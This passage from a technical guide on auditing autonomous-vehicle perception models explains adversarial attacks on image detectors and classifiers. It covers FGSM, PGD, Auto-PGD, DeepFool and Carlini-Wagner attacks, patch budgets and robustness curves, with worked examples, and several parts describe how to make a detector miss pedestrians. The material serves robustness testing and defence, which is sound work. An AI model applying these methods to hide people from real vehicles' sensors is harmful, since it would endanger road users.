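The value of ε is harder to justify. The usual argument for a small ε is that it can't change what the picture shows, so the correct answer stays the same, but Lp norms match human vision poorly. Gilmer and colleagues observe that shifting an image by one pixel is barely noticeable, yet for most images it counts as a large change in any Lp norm. Winter and colleagues prefer measures designed to reflect human perception. An auditor can defend a budget of 8/255 as a convention that allows comparison with other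 models, but not as the limit of what a real attacker could do. Testing several budgets makes the verdict depend less on any one of them.

### Stating a patch budget

A patch attack can change the pixels inside the patch completely, so ε is not a useful measure of its size. The budget instead limits the patch's area, position and appearance. *PBCAT* (2025) distinguishes a patch, which occupies a fixed region such as a square, from an adversarial texture, which can cover an object's whole surface. A clothing pattern that covers the whole body therefore has a much larger budget than a printed sheet on the chest.

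Patch area can be stated as a share of the object, a physical size or a number of pixels. By default, *AdvScene* (2026) uses patches that cover 20% of the target object. For a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide, that is about 0.17 square metres, or nearly three A4 sheets. A camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels would record a square patch of this size as about 82 pixels wide at 10 metres and 21 at 40 metres. At the longer distance, the patch still covers the same share of the pedestrian, but the detector receives only a sixteenth as many patch pixels. *AdvScene* therefore reports success separately for different distances and angles.

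The auditor states where the patch may go (on the object, beside it or on the road) and whether the attacker can choose the best spot. Limits on the patch's appearance include the colours a printer can reproduce and, if the pattern must not arouse suspicion, what it has to look like.

### Do digital attacks measure a real threat?

In the usual digital test, the attacker can alter every pixel, but each by only a few intensity levels. Critics have objected to the limit on the change, and also to the assumed access, because nobody at the roadside can control every pixel in a camera image. Shen and colleagues excluded from their survey any paper that assumed digital changes without explaining how an attacker could make them in a driving context.

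Gilmer and colleagues object to the limit. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes unnoticeable, and found no compelling example. An attacker can knock a stop sign over, which always works, without the effort and expertise needed to make a subtly altered sign that may not fool the car. Since signs also fall over in the wind, designers have to prepare for missing ones anyway.

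This argument is strong for stop signs but weaker for pedestrians. The simple way to hide a pedestrian is to put them behind a parked van, where a human driver couldn't see them either. A pattern that hides a clearly visible person from the detector causes a failure that a competent driver would avoid, and no map would show the person. This is a reason to test patches, but an attacker who changes the whole image is still an unrealistic model of someone at the roadside.

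Carlini and colleagues accept that such threat models are "highly limited", but defend the tests. (Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers.) One reason they give is that an attack searches for the worst case, while random testing finds it only by chance. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. They also argue that a system that fails a digital test is almost certainly weak against realistic attacks, although passing one does not imply robustness to them.

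The worst-case argument holds only within the budget. Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence for handwritten digits that nobody had broken within its L∞ limit. When they changed only the background and left the digits readable, the defence failed every time. Drawing random lines across the image also fooled it, after a median of six attempts. A good score at 8/255 is therefore weak evidence of robustness to patches, which lie far outside that budget.

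*PBCAT* tested detectors trained with an earlier method to resist small L∞ perturbations and found that they were also more robust to physically realisable patches and textures. So the two weaknesses overlap, at least for the detectors tested. But the result concerns the effects of training, so it does not show that every detector that fails at 8/255 will also miss a person wearing a printed pattern. Calling that "almost certain" seems too strong.

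*PADetBench* (2024) points out that physical experiments are slow, expensive and nearly impossible to repeat under identical conditions. A digital test can compare the same image with and without the attack, but in physical tests, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) notes, small changes in viewpoint, light and vehicle position affect every comparison.

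However, acting on a digital result can make a model worse at its ordinary task, because many defences reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one hardened classifier was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, a rate few roads would approach. In a dissent printed in the same paper, Goodfellow replies that security depends on more than the number of errors, because an attacker can exploit an error that is easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. For a vehicle, the severity of each error also matters, so the auditor should ask for the hardened model's accuracy on unaltered images of pedestrians before recommending it.

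### Using a digital result in an audit

Suppose a detector finds 100 pedestrians in unaltered images and loses 90 of them under a hiding attack with a budget of 8/255. The auditor can fail the model if the requirement specifies that budget. Otherwise, the result justifies demanding patch tests that also try to hide pedestrians, and it gives the developer a baseline for the next version. The auditor cannot use it to estimate how many pedestrians a printed pattern would hide or how many the vehicle would hit.

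If the detector loses only two of the 100 and the attack was strong enough, the result supports the claim that the detector resists the attacks tried, on these images and within this budget. The requirement about the A3 pattern would still be untested.

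## Fixed-budget gradient attacks: FGSM, PGD and their successors

Once the auditor has fixed a budget ε, the most direct white-box attack is to look for the change to the input within that budget that raises the loss most. FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD all do this by following the gradient, but they differ in the number and size of their steps. The auditor can also choose which loss to raise. These choices can shift the same model's measured robust accuracy by tens of percentage points.

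### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the loss with its linear approximation around the image:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient entry for pixel value i. Under an L∞ limit, each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, regardless of the others. The sum is therefore largest when every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient entry, up if gᵢ is positive and down if it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

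x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The software then clips the result to the valid pixel range. The attack needs only one gradient, and under the approximation the loss rises by ε Σ|gᵢ|.

Suppose a linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and bias −0.7 reports a pedestrian when its score is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), the score is 1 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.2, so it reports a pedestrian. To lower the score, FGSM subtracts ε from the first and third inputs, which have positive weights, and adds ε to the second, which has a negative weight. The score falls by (2 + 1 + 0.5)ε = 3.5ε, so the decision flips once ε exceeds 0.2/3.5, or about 0.057. With ε = 0.06, the input becomes (0.44, 0.46, 0.54) and the score −0.01. Of the eight ways to move all three inputs up or down by 0.06, only this one flips the decision.

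For a linear classifier the approximation is exact, so no other change within the budget lowers the score further. Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

The effect of FGSM grows with the number of inputs. If a classifier has n inputs and the average size of its weights is m, FGSM shifts the score by εmn. Changes with random signs mostly cancel out, so their typical effect grows only with √n. For a two-megapixel colour image, which has six million values, the FGSM shift is about 2,500 times larger than the typical random one if all weights are the same size. Models that take larger images aren't necessarily more fragile, because training may give each pixel a smaller weight.

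Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for FGSM to work. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption on networks that are linear only within separate regions of the input space. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many of these regions, typically more than a line in a random direction did. The gradient at the original image therefore describes the network's behavior only at the start of the line, although a full FGSM step often succeeds.

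### Many small steps: the iterative method and PGD

A natural remedy is to recompute the gradient along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this with their basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM with a small step size α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xᵗ), y)))

Clip keeps every pixel value within ε of the original and within the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one grey level, and their rule for the number of steps gives 10 when ε = 8. They tested the attacks on 50,000 photographs with the Inception v3 classifier. FGSM halved the accuracy at the smallest budget, two grey levels, but raising the budget to as much as 32 levels hardly made it stronger. The iterative method was more effective than FGSM at budgets below 48.

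Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard version. With restarts, it works like this:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value, and clip the result to the valid range.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
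3. Project the image back into the budget by cutting any total change larger than ε back to ε.
4. Clip any value below 0 or above 255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the chosen number of steps, checking each time whether the model fails.
6. Start again from a new random point. The attack succeeds on the image if any of the runs succeeds.

With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel value of 100 might start at 105 and move to 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. A value of 250 could reach 258 within the budget, but clipping stops it at 255. Under an L2 limit, the step is the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the projection shortens δ to length ε if it is longer.

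PGD is nearly identical to the basic iterative method, except that it starts from a random point. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise testers to pair one of them with a different kind of attack instead of running both.

### How one step can miss a failure

Suppose an image has only two pixels, the attacker can change them by a and b, each between −2 and 2, and the loss is

L = a − b + ab

The model fails when L exceeds 2. At the original image, where a = b = 0, the gradient is (1, −1). FGSM moves to (2, −2), where the linear approximation predicts a loss of 4. The actual loss there is 0 because the nonlinear term ab equals −4.

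| Attack | Path of (a, b) | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (0, 0) → (2, −2) | 0 |
| Steps of 1 from the original image | (0, 0) → (1, −1), where the gradient is zero | 1 |
| Steps of 1 from a random start | (0.5, 1) → (1.5, 0) → (2, 1) → (2, 2) | 4 |

Small steps help a little, but only the random start leads to a failure.

Mądry and colleagues found the same order on real networks that they had trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, scored 87.3% on unaltered images. With ε = 8 grey levels, it scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 PGD steps and 45.8% under 20. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, restarts lowered accuracy from 93.2% after a single run of 40 steps to 90.4% after 20 such runs. A single run of 100 steps left 91.8%.

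They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked the same networks with a more varied set of methods and lowered the reported accuracy only from 47.04% to 44.04% on photographs and from 89.62% to 88.50% on digits. The same methods lowered the accuracy of several other defended models by more than 30 points.

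### Auto-PGD: a step size that adjusts itself

With a fixed step size, PGD can get stuck cycling between points. In the two-pixel example, an attack that starts at (0.7, −0.6) and takes steps of 1 alternates forever between that point and (1.7, −1.6). Halving the step three times, each time continuing from the best point so far, lets the attack escape the cycle and reach the maximum of 4.

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD automates this kind of correction. The tester sets only the number of steps. The step size starts at 2ε, and each move also keeps a quarter of the previous one as momentum. At set checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if either of two conditions holds:

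- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss
- the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the algorithm did not halve the step size there

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack therefore explores the budget with large steps first, then refines its best result.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but the average gain was small. It reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the ordinary version that most often did best. Switching that version from cross-entropy to a margin loss lowered the average to 50.42%, so the loss mattered more than the step rule.

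Auto-PGD supplies two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, a fixed set that is still a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

### Why cross-entropy can stall

A classifier computes one raw score, or logit, zᵢ for each class and converts the logits into probabilities pᵢ that add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class, and its gradient is

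(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

When the model is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so the gradient is tiny. A signed step ignores the gradient's size, so this matters only if the computer rounds the gradient to zero. If the correct logit exceeds every other logit by at least 110, each wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸ or less, which is below the smallest positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent. The gradient is then exactly zero, and the attack leaves the image unchanged. A developer could cause this by multiplying all logits by a large constant, which would not change any of the model's decisions.

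A margin loss uses the logits directly:

margin = (largest wrong logit) − z_y

The margin loss, which comes from Carlini and Wagner's work, is positive exactly when the model is wrong, and it doesn't flatten out just because the model is confident. Extreme scaling of the logits can still cause numerical problems, so Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, which cancels any scaling. DLR needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on an output that only separates "object" from "no object".

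One of the models tested had 93.52% accuracy on unaltered images and 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss and five restarts lowered its accuracy to 0.49%. An auditor who had run only the cross-entropy attack would have passed a model with almost no robustness.

Targeting particular wrong classes can also strengthen an attack. Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with the DLR loss against each of the nine most likely wrong classes in turn. In 35 of 36 comparisons on photographs, this left accuracy lower than the untargeted version did, by up to 12.48 points.

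### What the auditor chooses and reports

Besides the budget ε, the auditor has to choose the number of steps, the step size α, the number of restarts and the loss. With ε = 8 and α = 1, a pixel that starts 8 levels below its original value needs 16 steps to reach 8 levels above it, so a 10-step attack can't cover the whole range. As a rough guide for photographs at a budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks with steps of one grey level generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, and that at least 10 random starts have proved effective. These numbers do not suit every model, as *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that the best step size and number of steps vary substantially between defences.

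Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. The results for one defended model in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) show why this is useful:

| PGD steps | 20 | 40 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.73% | 45.33% | 42.36% | 41.58% | 40.94% |

An auditor who stopped at 20 steps would have overstated the accuracy by almost nine points, though the paper says the extra steps had no great effect. Doubling the steps to 40 would have revealed the problem. Two papers on another defence, logit pairing, reached similar conclusions. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports that raising the number of steps from the default of 20 to 100 significantly reduced accuracy. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) recommends searching systematically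 over PGD's settings and using many restarts.

An auditor could record the attack as follows so that another laboratory can repeat it: "We ran untargeted PGD with an L∞ limit of ε = 8 of 255 levels, a step size of α = 1 level, 200 steps and 10 random starts, once with cross-entropy and once with the margin loss. We counted an image as failed if the model was wrong at any step of any run. Increasing the number of steps to 400 lowered accuracy by a further 0.3 points."

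### Reading a curve of loss against steps

The auditor should plot the loss at every step for at least a few images, with one line per random start.

| Shape of the curve | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Still rising at the end | Too few steps, or steps too small | Double the number of steps |
| Zigzags without lasting gain | Steps too large | Halve α or use Auto-PGD |
| Flat from the beginning | Gradient is zero or useless | Check the gradient and change the loss |
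| Levels off at different heights for different starts | Several local maxima | Add restarts |
| Levels off at the same height for all starts | This attack has converged | Try a different kind of attack |

Even in the last case, a better attack may exist. A flat curve can be a sign of gradient masking, where the model isn't robust but its gradients are useless for an attack.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turned the first row of the table into an automatic check. The check tracks the best loss so far and flags an attack as unfinished if the last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement. The paper also reported a bug in the PGD code of the four most-used Python attack libraries at the time. The code returned the last image of a run even when an earlier one had fooled the model, so it missed successful attacks. An auditor should check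 whether the installed version still has this bug.

The level of a loss curve is harder to interpret than its shape. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained two small networks on pictures of clothes, one with PGD attacks of ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2. Under attacks of ε = 0.1, the networks had similar average losses, which ended 0.052 apart, and similar accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%. Under attacks of ε = 0.2, their accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule contrasts the similar losses with these very different accuracies, but the two results come from different attack budgets. The experiment is better evidence that a result at one budget can't be assumed to hold at a larger one.

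### FGSM as a quick check

An attack on 500 images with 100 steps, 10 starts and two losses takes a million forward and backward passes, while FGSM takes 500, so it makes sense to run FGSM first. If FGSM already causes more failures than the requirement allows, the auditor can fail the model without a longer test. The FGSM result can also help check the PGD set-up. PGD should find more failures at the same budget, so if it finds fewer, its settings or code are probably wrong.

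Passing an FGSM test alone is weak evidence of robustness. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on FGSM images that reached 85.18% accuracy on unaltered images but 0% under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows such a collapse during training. At around the 13th epoch, accuracy suddenly rose under FGSM and fell under 10-step PGD, so someone watching only the FGSM score would have thought the model was improving.

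The cause seems to be that training bends the loss surface near the images until a single gradient no longer points towards the failures. *Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (2020) found that accuracy under PGD dropped at the same time as the curvature of the loss rose sharply. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared the directions chosen by a one-step and a multi-step attack. The average cosine similarity between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.13 for a standard classifier and 0.02 for one trained on one-step attacks. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient made the one-step attack considerably stronger.

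FGSM also underestimates weaknesses in driving models. *Adversarial Attacks on Faster R-CNN Model for Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested a detector on street scenes from the ApolloScape dataset. PGD severely reduced its accuracy, while FGSM had a more limited effect.

### Outputs with many boxes, pixels or distances

The random start, signed step, projection and clipping work the same way for any differentiable perception model. The loss varies because the attacker must first decide which errors count.

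Nguyen and colleagues explain that an attacker can make a detector miss objects by lowering the scores for whether candidate boxes contain anything, or report objects that aren't there by raising those scores. A depth model has no classes, so the auditor has to define failure as an error of a certain size, and should specify whether the attack must make objects appear too near or too far away.

When a model has many outputs, an attack can raise the total loss without causing any new errors. Suppose a segmentation model already mislabels one pixel and gives its correct class a probability of 10⁻⁶. Lowering that to 10⁻⁹ adds 6.9 to the summed cross-entropy but changes no label. In a two-class model, lowering the correct class's probability from 0.9 to 0.49 at another pixel creates a new error but adds only 0.6. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, identify this as a reason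 why ordinary PGD converges slowly on segmentation models and can make them look more robust than they are. They compared six losses on Cityscapes street scenes and two other datasets, using Auto-PGD with 300 steps and one random start for every loss so that differences in the results would come from the loss.

When an auditor restarts an attack on a classifier several times, an image counts as failed if any run succeeds. Detectors and segmentation models need a different rule because mAP and mIoU are computed over the whole test set. The auditor has to choose one run per image by a stated criterion, such as the number of missed pedestrians, before computing the score.

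## Smallest-change attacks: DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner

PGD needs a budget before it can start, and any particular value of ε is hard to justify. An attack can instead leave the budget open, as Szegedy and colleagues did, and look for the smallest change that makes the model fail:

min over δ of ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to the model failing on x + δ and x + δ being a valid image.

A smallest-change attack estimates the distance from each image to the nearest point on the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all images where the model's answer changes.

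### Distance to a flat boundary

The three-input classifier that illustrated FGSM has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and gives its input a score of 0.2, so it reports a pedestrian. Its decision boundary is the flat plane where the score is zero. The shortest way to a plane is perpendicular to it, which here means along the weights:

distance = |score| / ‖w‖₂ = 0.2 / √(4 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.2 / 2.29 ≈ 0.087

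The change is −(0.2/5.25) · w, or (−0.076, 0.038, −0.019), and it brings the score to exactly zero. FGSM needed ε = 0.057 to reach the same boundary, and moving all three inputs by that much gives an L2 length of 0.099. The perpendicular change is smaller in the L2 norm, but it is larger in the L∞ norm because it moves the first input by 0.076, further than FGSM moves any input.

### DeepFool: repeated projection

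Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied this formula to neural networks by treating the network as linear around the current image. With y as the original class and zₖ as the logit of class k, the attack works like this:

1. Compute all the logits and their gradients at the current image.
2. For every other class k, estimate the distance to its boundary as (z_y − zₖ) / ‖∇zₖ − ∇z_y‖₂.
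3. Move to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, in the direction ∇zₖ − ∇z_y.
4. If the model still gives the original answer, repeat from step 1.
5. Multiply the total change by 1.02.

The runner-up class does not always have the nearest decision boundary. If its logit is 1 below the top and the gradient difference has length 2, its boundary is about 0.5 away. If another class has a logit 3 below the top and a gradient difference of length 10, its boundary is about 0.3 away.

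DeepFool's last step, the overshoot, is needed because the projections can approach a curved boundary without ever crossing it. Suppose a model has one input x and the score x² − 0.25, so its boundary is at x = 0.5. Starting from x = 1, DeepFool moves to 0.625, then 0.5125, then 0.5002. Enlarging the total change by 2% moves x to 0.490, which is across the boundary.

For an L∞ limit, DeepFool instead divides by the sum of the absolute gradient entries and moves every pixel value by the same amount. On the linear classifier, this gives 0.2/3.5, or 0.057, the same as FGSM.

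Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. On GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier from 2014, the average change had an L2 length equal to 0.19% of the image's. FGSM needed 4.7% with a budget just large enough to fool the model on 90% of the images. However, DeepFool can't aim for a chosen wrong answer, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) points out. It can show how small a change makes a model misread a stop sign, but it can't test for a specific misreading such as "speed limit 80".

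### Why the result is only an upper bound

If DeepFool finds a change of length 0.5 that fools the model, the smallest such change is at most 0.5 long and may well be shorter. DeepFool follows the nearest boundary at each step and stops at the first crossing, without searching for a closer one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that it may miss the optimum, though they believed their results were close to it.

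In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), Croce and Hein warned that existing attacks sometimes "drastically overestimate" the smallest change needed to fool a model. An auditor would need a formal proof to report the measured distance as a safe distance.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the size of the change and the model's error into one formula and minimised both together. For an original image x, an altered image x′ and a chosen wrong class t, their L2 attack minimises

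‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(largest other logit − z_t, −κ), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The first term is the squared distance. The second is a margin, weighted by c, that stays positive until class t has the highest logit.

**Keeping pixels valid.** The attack adjusts w, which can be any number, instead of the pixel value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, x′ always lies between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step would also keep pixels in range, but Carlini and Wagner note that it can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next.

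**Finding the weight.** On the linear classifier, with "no pedestrian" as the target and its logit fixed at zero, a weight of c = 0.05 gives a best change of length 0.057. This lowers the score only to 0.07, so the attack fails. From c = 0.076 upwards, the best change has length 0.087 and reaches the boundary. Raising c further makes no difference in this linear case, but in a real network it makes the first steps move quickly towards the wrong class by a longer route. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works. In their comparison of loss functions, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each.

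With the confidence κ set to 0, the attack's objective does not push the change past the decision boundary. A larger κ pushes it further, until class t leads by κ. On the linear classifier, κ = 0.1 would lengthen the change from 0.087 to 0.131. The longer change makes the error more decisive and more likely to carry over to another model.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the second term, and cross-entropy was among the worst. Its gradient was about 500,000 times smaller near the original image than at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c worked for the whole search.

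The Carlini and Wagner attack found much smaller changes than DeepFool. On small photographs, the average L2 length of the changes was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, so DeepFool had made that classifier look five times as robust as it was. On large photographs, the lengths were 0.32 and 0.91. However, the Carlini and Wagner attack typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier L2 attacks.

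Carlini and Wagner rounded every image to whole grey levels before counting a success, because rounding can undo changes this small. When rounding undid an attack, they repaired it by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

### How it broke defensive distillation

Defensive distillation was a leading defence at the time. The developer trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature. The developer then trains a second network of the same shape at the same temperature, using the first network's output probabilities as labels, and deploys it without the division. The defence had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that it also withstood FGSM.

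Training at T = 100 and then removing the division by T makes the logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482 on average. At that scale the gradient of the cross-entropy usually rounds to zero, so it gave attacks that relied on it no direction for changing the input.

Carlini and Wagner first broke defensive distillation by slightly modifying an existing attack, as described in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). They scaled the logits back down before computing probabilities and made two other minor changes. The modified attack made the model output the chosen wrong digit for 96.4% of images. Their new attack works directly on the logits, so it needed no such modification, and it succeeded on every image.

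With a random target class, distillation increased the average L2 change from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on small photographs. Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal. Although the change nearly doubled on photographs, 0.60 across a 32 × 32 colour picture is under three grey levels per colour value. Raising the temperature from 1 to 100 had no visible effect on the L2 distance (correlation −0.05), although higher temperatures made older attacks fail increasingly often.

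They also broke the defence without using its gradients. Adversarial digits computed on an undefended network with κ = 40 fooled the distilled network nearly every time.

### FAB, DDN and FMN

Later attacks avoid the slow search over c. FAB (fast adaptive boundary), by Croce and Hein, projects onto the estimated boundary as DeepFool does, but restricts the projection to points with valid pixel values.

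DDN (decoupled direction and norm) uses the gradient only for the direction of the change and controls its length separately. It shortens the change if the current image fools the model and lengthens it otherwise. On the linear classifier, an attack that starts at length 0.100 and adjusts by 5% at each step would try 0.095, 0.090 and 0.086. The last is too short to flip the decision, so the attack lengthens the change again and continues toward 0.087. FMN (fast minimum-norm), introduced in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), adapts its limit on the size of the change in a similar way and also works with norms other than L2.

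*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of these and other attacks, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. An attack scores 100 if it always matches the smallest change that any attack found. The table gives L2 scores on three classifiers of small photographs. The scores are for the original authors' code where the benchmark included it.

| Attack | Undefended model | Adversarially trained model | Model with obscured gradients |
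|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 98.0 | 96.6 | 83.2 |
| FMN | 97.6 | 96.4 | 83.7 |
| Auto-PGD with a search over ε | 97.9 | 96.0 | 92.8 |
| FAB | 96.8 | 93.6 | 1.4 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 96.0 | 94.4 | 79.0 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 50.0 | 1.2 |

DeepFool is clearly out of date for measuring robustness. FAB did well until the gradients became unreliable, which suggests that projecting onto an estimated boundary works only when the estimate is good. On that third model, DeepFool still succeeded on about 92% of images, but with changes far larger than necessary. An auditor who looked only at the success rate would have missed the problem, and the average distance would have made the model look very robust.

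Results also depend on the software library. Under the same limit on passes, the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded on 100% of images against the adversarially trained model in one library and 61% in another. The scores are relative to the best attack in the pool, so a score of 98 means close to the smallest change that any attack in the pool found. These results are for image classifiers, and an auditor testing a perception model for driving would first have to define what counts as a failure.

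### A boundary for each perception task

**Object detection.** A detector reports an object only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* (2024) treats an object as undetected once its confidence falls below that threshold. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) looks for a small change that pushes the class confidence in the final boxes below it. This gives a condition for each box, but several candidate boxes usually cover the same pedestrian. Suppose three of them have confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5. If the attack suppresses only the first, the detector will report the second. The auditor can use this margin for a hiding attack:

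margin = threshold − (highest "pedestrian" confidence among boxes that overlap the real pedestrian)

The attack succeeds once the margin is positive. The measured distance depends on the detection threshold as well as the network. With the same network, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 makes every pedestrian harder to hide but causes more false alarms, so the auditor should test with the threshold that the vehicle uses. If an image shows several pedestrians, the auditor also has to say whether the attack must hide a particular one, any one or all of them. If any one is enough, the attack will hide whichever is easiest, perhaps a distant figure on the pavement.

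**Semantic segmentation.** A segmentation model classifies every pixel, so each pixel has its own decision boundary. In *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) count more than two million conditions for one Cityscapes image. They explain that classifier attacks don't carry over because Carlini and Wagner's search tunes only one weight, and DeepFool and FAB project onto one boundary at a time.

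The ALMA prox attack gives each pixel a separate weight, which rises while the pixel keeps its correct label and falls once the label is wrong. In each round, a gradient step pushes pixels towards wrong labels, then a second step trims the largest changes to a common cap, which lowers the L∞ norm. The attack counts as successful when 99% of the labelled pixels are wrong, so it gradually excludes the 1% that are hardest to change.

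On Cityscapes, ALMA prox needed an average L∞ change of 0.26 grey levels to fool DeepLabV3+, a widely used segmentation network, compared with 7.51 for the earlier attack by Xie and colleagues. Against a model trained to resist attacks, ALMA prox still needed only 1.01 levels. When the attack had to make the models output a plausible street scene instead of arbitrary errors, the averages rose to 1.17 levels for DeepLabV3+ and 3.92 for the model trained to resist attacks.

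Rounding would erase a change of 0.26 levels, and Rony and colleagues acknowledge that their attack doesn't produce valid digital images. To claim a failure at the camera, an auditor would have to show that a change of one whole level also causes the failure. That seems likely here, but a separate run would have to confirm it.

The 99% condition also suits driving poorly. A pedestrian 40 metres away, seen through a lens with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, fills about 85 × 25 pixels, or 0.1% of a Cityscapes image. An attack could meet the condition and still leave that pedestrian correctly labelled, while a much smaller change might be enough to mislabel only the pedestrian. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) reports the smallest changes found for lower shares of wrong pixels, but its attacks aimed for 99%, so these figures probably overstate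 the change needed for a lower share. A better condition for the missed-pedestrian hazard would be that the model labels 90% of the pedestrian's pixels as road.

**Depth estimation.** A depth model outputs numbers that vary smoothly with the image, so it has no decision boundary until the auditor sets an error tolerance. Suppose a car is 10 metres away, the model's average prediction over the car's pixels is 10.5 metres, and the auditor counts anything above 12 metres as a failure. The attack must then raise that average by 1.5 metres. If the gradient of the average has length 30 (metres per unit of L2 change), DeepFool's first step would be 1.5/30 = 0.05. With a failure threshold of 15 metres, it would be 4.5/30 = 0.15. Accepting the larger error would make the same model look three times as robust. The auditor should therefore set the threshold before the test and base it on the vehicle's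 requirements, such as how late it can start braking.

### From distances to a robustness curve

Once every test case has a smallest change, the robust accuracy at any budget is the share of cases whose smallest change exceeds that budget. Suppose a hiding attack on ten pedestrians finds smallest changes of 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 9, 12 and 20 grey levels, where 0 means the detector missed the pedestrian without any attack.

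| Budget in grey levels | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians still detected | 90% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 10% |

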